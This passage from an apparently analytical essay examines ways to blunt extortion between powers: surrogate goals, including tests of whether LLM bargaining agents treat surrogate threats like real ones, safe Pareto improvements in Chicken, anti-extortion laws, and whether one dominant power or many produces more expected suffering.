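Another proposal is to make threats harmless when they are carried out. A party gives its representative an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, that the party doesn't really care about. The representative responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against the party's real goals. Caspar Oesterheld worked out the idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

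*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same cost and chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a policy of refusing every demand, this leaves Alice no worse off, so she has less reason to resist it.

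The agent must respond to surrogate threats in the same way as ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could do this. Simply explaining the idea to a model worked poorly. Training it on examples brought its responses to the two kinds of threat much closer together. So did having it first translate the surrogate threat into an ordinary one, then answer that in a separate session with no mention of surrogate goals. The translation method also had the fewest side effects, changing the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5% in situations that involved burning money but no threat.

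These tests used fairly old models, such as GPT-4, and the models could only give in or refuse. The tests also left out the hardest part, which is convincing a suspicious rival that the agent really cares about burnt money. A threatener who doubts this will keep threatening what Bob really values.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines a related difficulty, which is that the target does not know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. In one of Clifton's examples, the threatener gains 5 if its threat succeeds. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, it loses 2 by attacking the real goal or 1.9 by attacking the surrogate, so it should prefer the surrogate. But if it would in fact lose only 1.5 by attacking the real goal, it will attack that instead. The target could allow for this by choosing a surrogate that the threatener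 would lose only 0.5 by attacking. Threats would then be worth making if the target had a 9% chance of conceding, compared with 29% before, so the target would probably face more of them.

Surrogate goals would be most useful against a threatener who is indifferent to suffering, and much less useful against one who wants the suffering as well as the concession. A threat aimed at a surrogate goal, such as burning money, would not satisfy a sadist or someone who wants to punish heretics.

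### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the terms of a conflict that leave no party worse off than it would have been, and sometimes leave at least one better off, however the parties would have behaved. The parties don't have to agree on what would have happened without the change. This is useful because each side in a game of Chicken may claim that it would have dared and the other would have swerved.

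In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two sides agree to play a symbolic version of Chicken first and let its outcome decide what they really do. They can also pay each other, and one side has the extra option of conceding outright, which it would never normally choose.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
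| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives to dare or swerve are the same as before. Neither side should change its strategy, and each does at least as well as before in every case. If both dare in the symbolic game, a lottery decides the result, with about a 42% chance of a real crash and otherwise both swerving. The worst outcome is therefore milder on average, but a real crash is still possible.

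*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to parties that let computer programs act for them. The programs can "renegotiate", replacing the outcome they would have reached with one that is at least as good for both parties.

In the Chicken example, both sides must be able to bind themselves to the agreement, which rival powers often can't do. They also have to choose among many possible improvements, each of which may suit one side better. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on many randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements available more often but tended to make the choice among them more contentious.

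An agreement can also benefit the bargainers without benefiting the hostages, who have no say in it. The hostages benefit only if one of the bargainers cares about them and the agreement makes it less likely that anyone will hurt them.

### Laws against extortion

States deal with extortion among their citizens by punishing it. Suppose a common authority punished anyone it caught making a threat, whether or not the threat succeeded. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of concession, the threat gained 7 on average, so an authority that caught half of all extortionists could make it unprofitable by fining them more than 14. Such a law would protect compassionate parties without requiring them to abandon any hostages. Clifton notes that the law also makes threats less credible, because it typically won't let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry one out.

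MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with different values would all agree to such a legal system, or that it would be stable. Those who expected to gain from extortion would have to accept the law or be forced to obey it. Threats are also hard to define precisely. A power that offers to stop mistreating its prisoners in return for aid might be making a humane bargain, or it might have started mistreating them to get the aid.

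Leskelä imagines a less intrusive authority that would only verify commitments, and hopes its founders would forbid its use for extortion. Such a ban would make threats somewhat less credible, but it could not stop a power that already had a reputation for cruelty. If the authority could punish any power in the world, it would nearly be a singleton itself, with the same risk of capture.

### Whether threats require many powers

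Having more powers creates more opportunities for extortion. Five powers form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. Suppose each pair has the same small chance x that one threat is carried out, in which case the threatener fills a tenth of its own territory with suffering. The expected share of all territory filled with suffering is 0.2x with five equal powers and 0.95x with twenty. This share grows almost in proportion to the number of powers, even though each has a smaller territory. But a target would also have more potential allies, so x might fall as the number of powers rose.

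Clifton's agenda says that a single dominant actor would, at first sight, make conflict less likely, but only "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". The years before that could be the most dangerous. Rivals that expected to lose their independence for good would have little to gain from restraint, and might threaten almost anything to stop the leading power. Suppose the struggle for dominance carried a 2% chance of someone carrying out a terrible threat, while a stable divided world carried a 0.1% chance each year. After about 20 years, the divided world's total risk would exceed the risk from the struggle. A failed attempt at unification would be worse than either, because the world would go through the struggle and still be divided afterwards.

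Provinces, parties and criminal gangs inside a singleton could still take hostages, and its government, if compassionate, would be as open to extortion as a compassionate state is now. But its police would have authority everywhere, and by Bostrom's definition no faction could threaten its supremacy, so threats from factions would probably be smaller than those between independent powers.

The ruler's threats against their own subjects are a greater worry. The totalitarian terror that Caplan describes consisted largely of governments carrying out such threats. A ruler risks little by punishing subjects who can't retaliate, and the punishment warns millions of others. If a ruler of a billion people terrified 99% of them into obedience and punished the rest, ten million people would suffer. But tyrants in a divided world terrorise their subjects too, so this suffering belongs in the chance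 of cruelty, p1 or pN, and not in t.

Only the additional threats in a divided world therefore count against it. Let t1 be the expected harm from factions within a single power and from the struggle to create it. The single power then leads to more expected suffering when

p1 + t1 > pN × (1 − r) + t

In the earlier example with r at 0.1, the two are equally bad when t exceeds t1 by half a percentage point. If t1 were zero, twenty powers would reach that point if each pair had about a 0.5% chance of an executed threat of the size described above, and five powers would reach it if each pair had a 2.5% chance. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower. The historical record includes threats against hostages and cities, but no case of a power creating victims to use as leverage.
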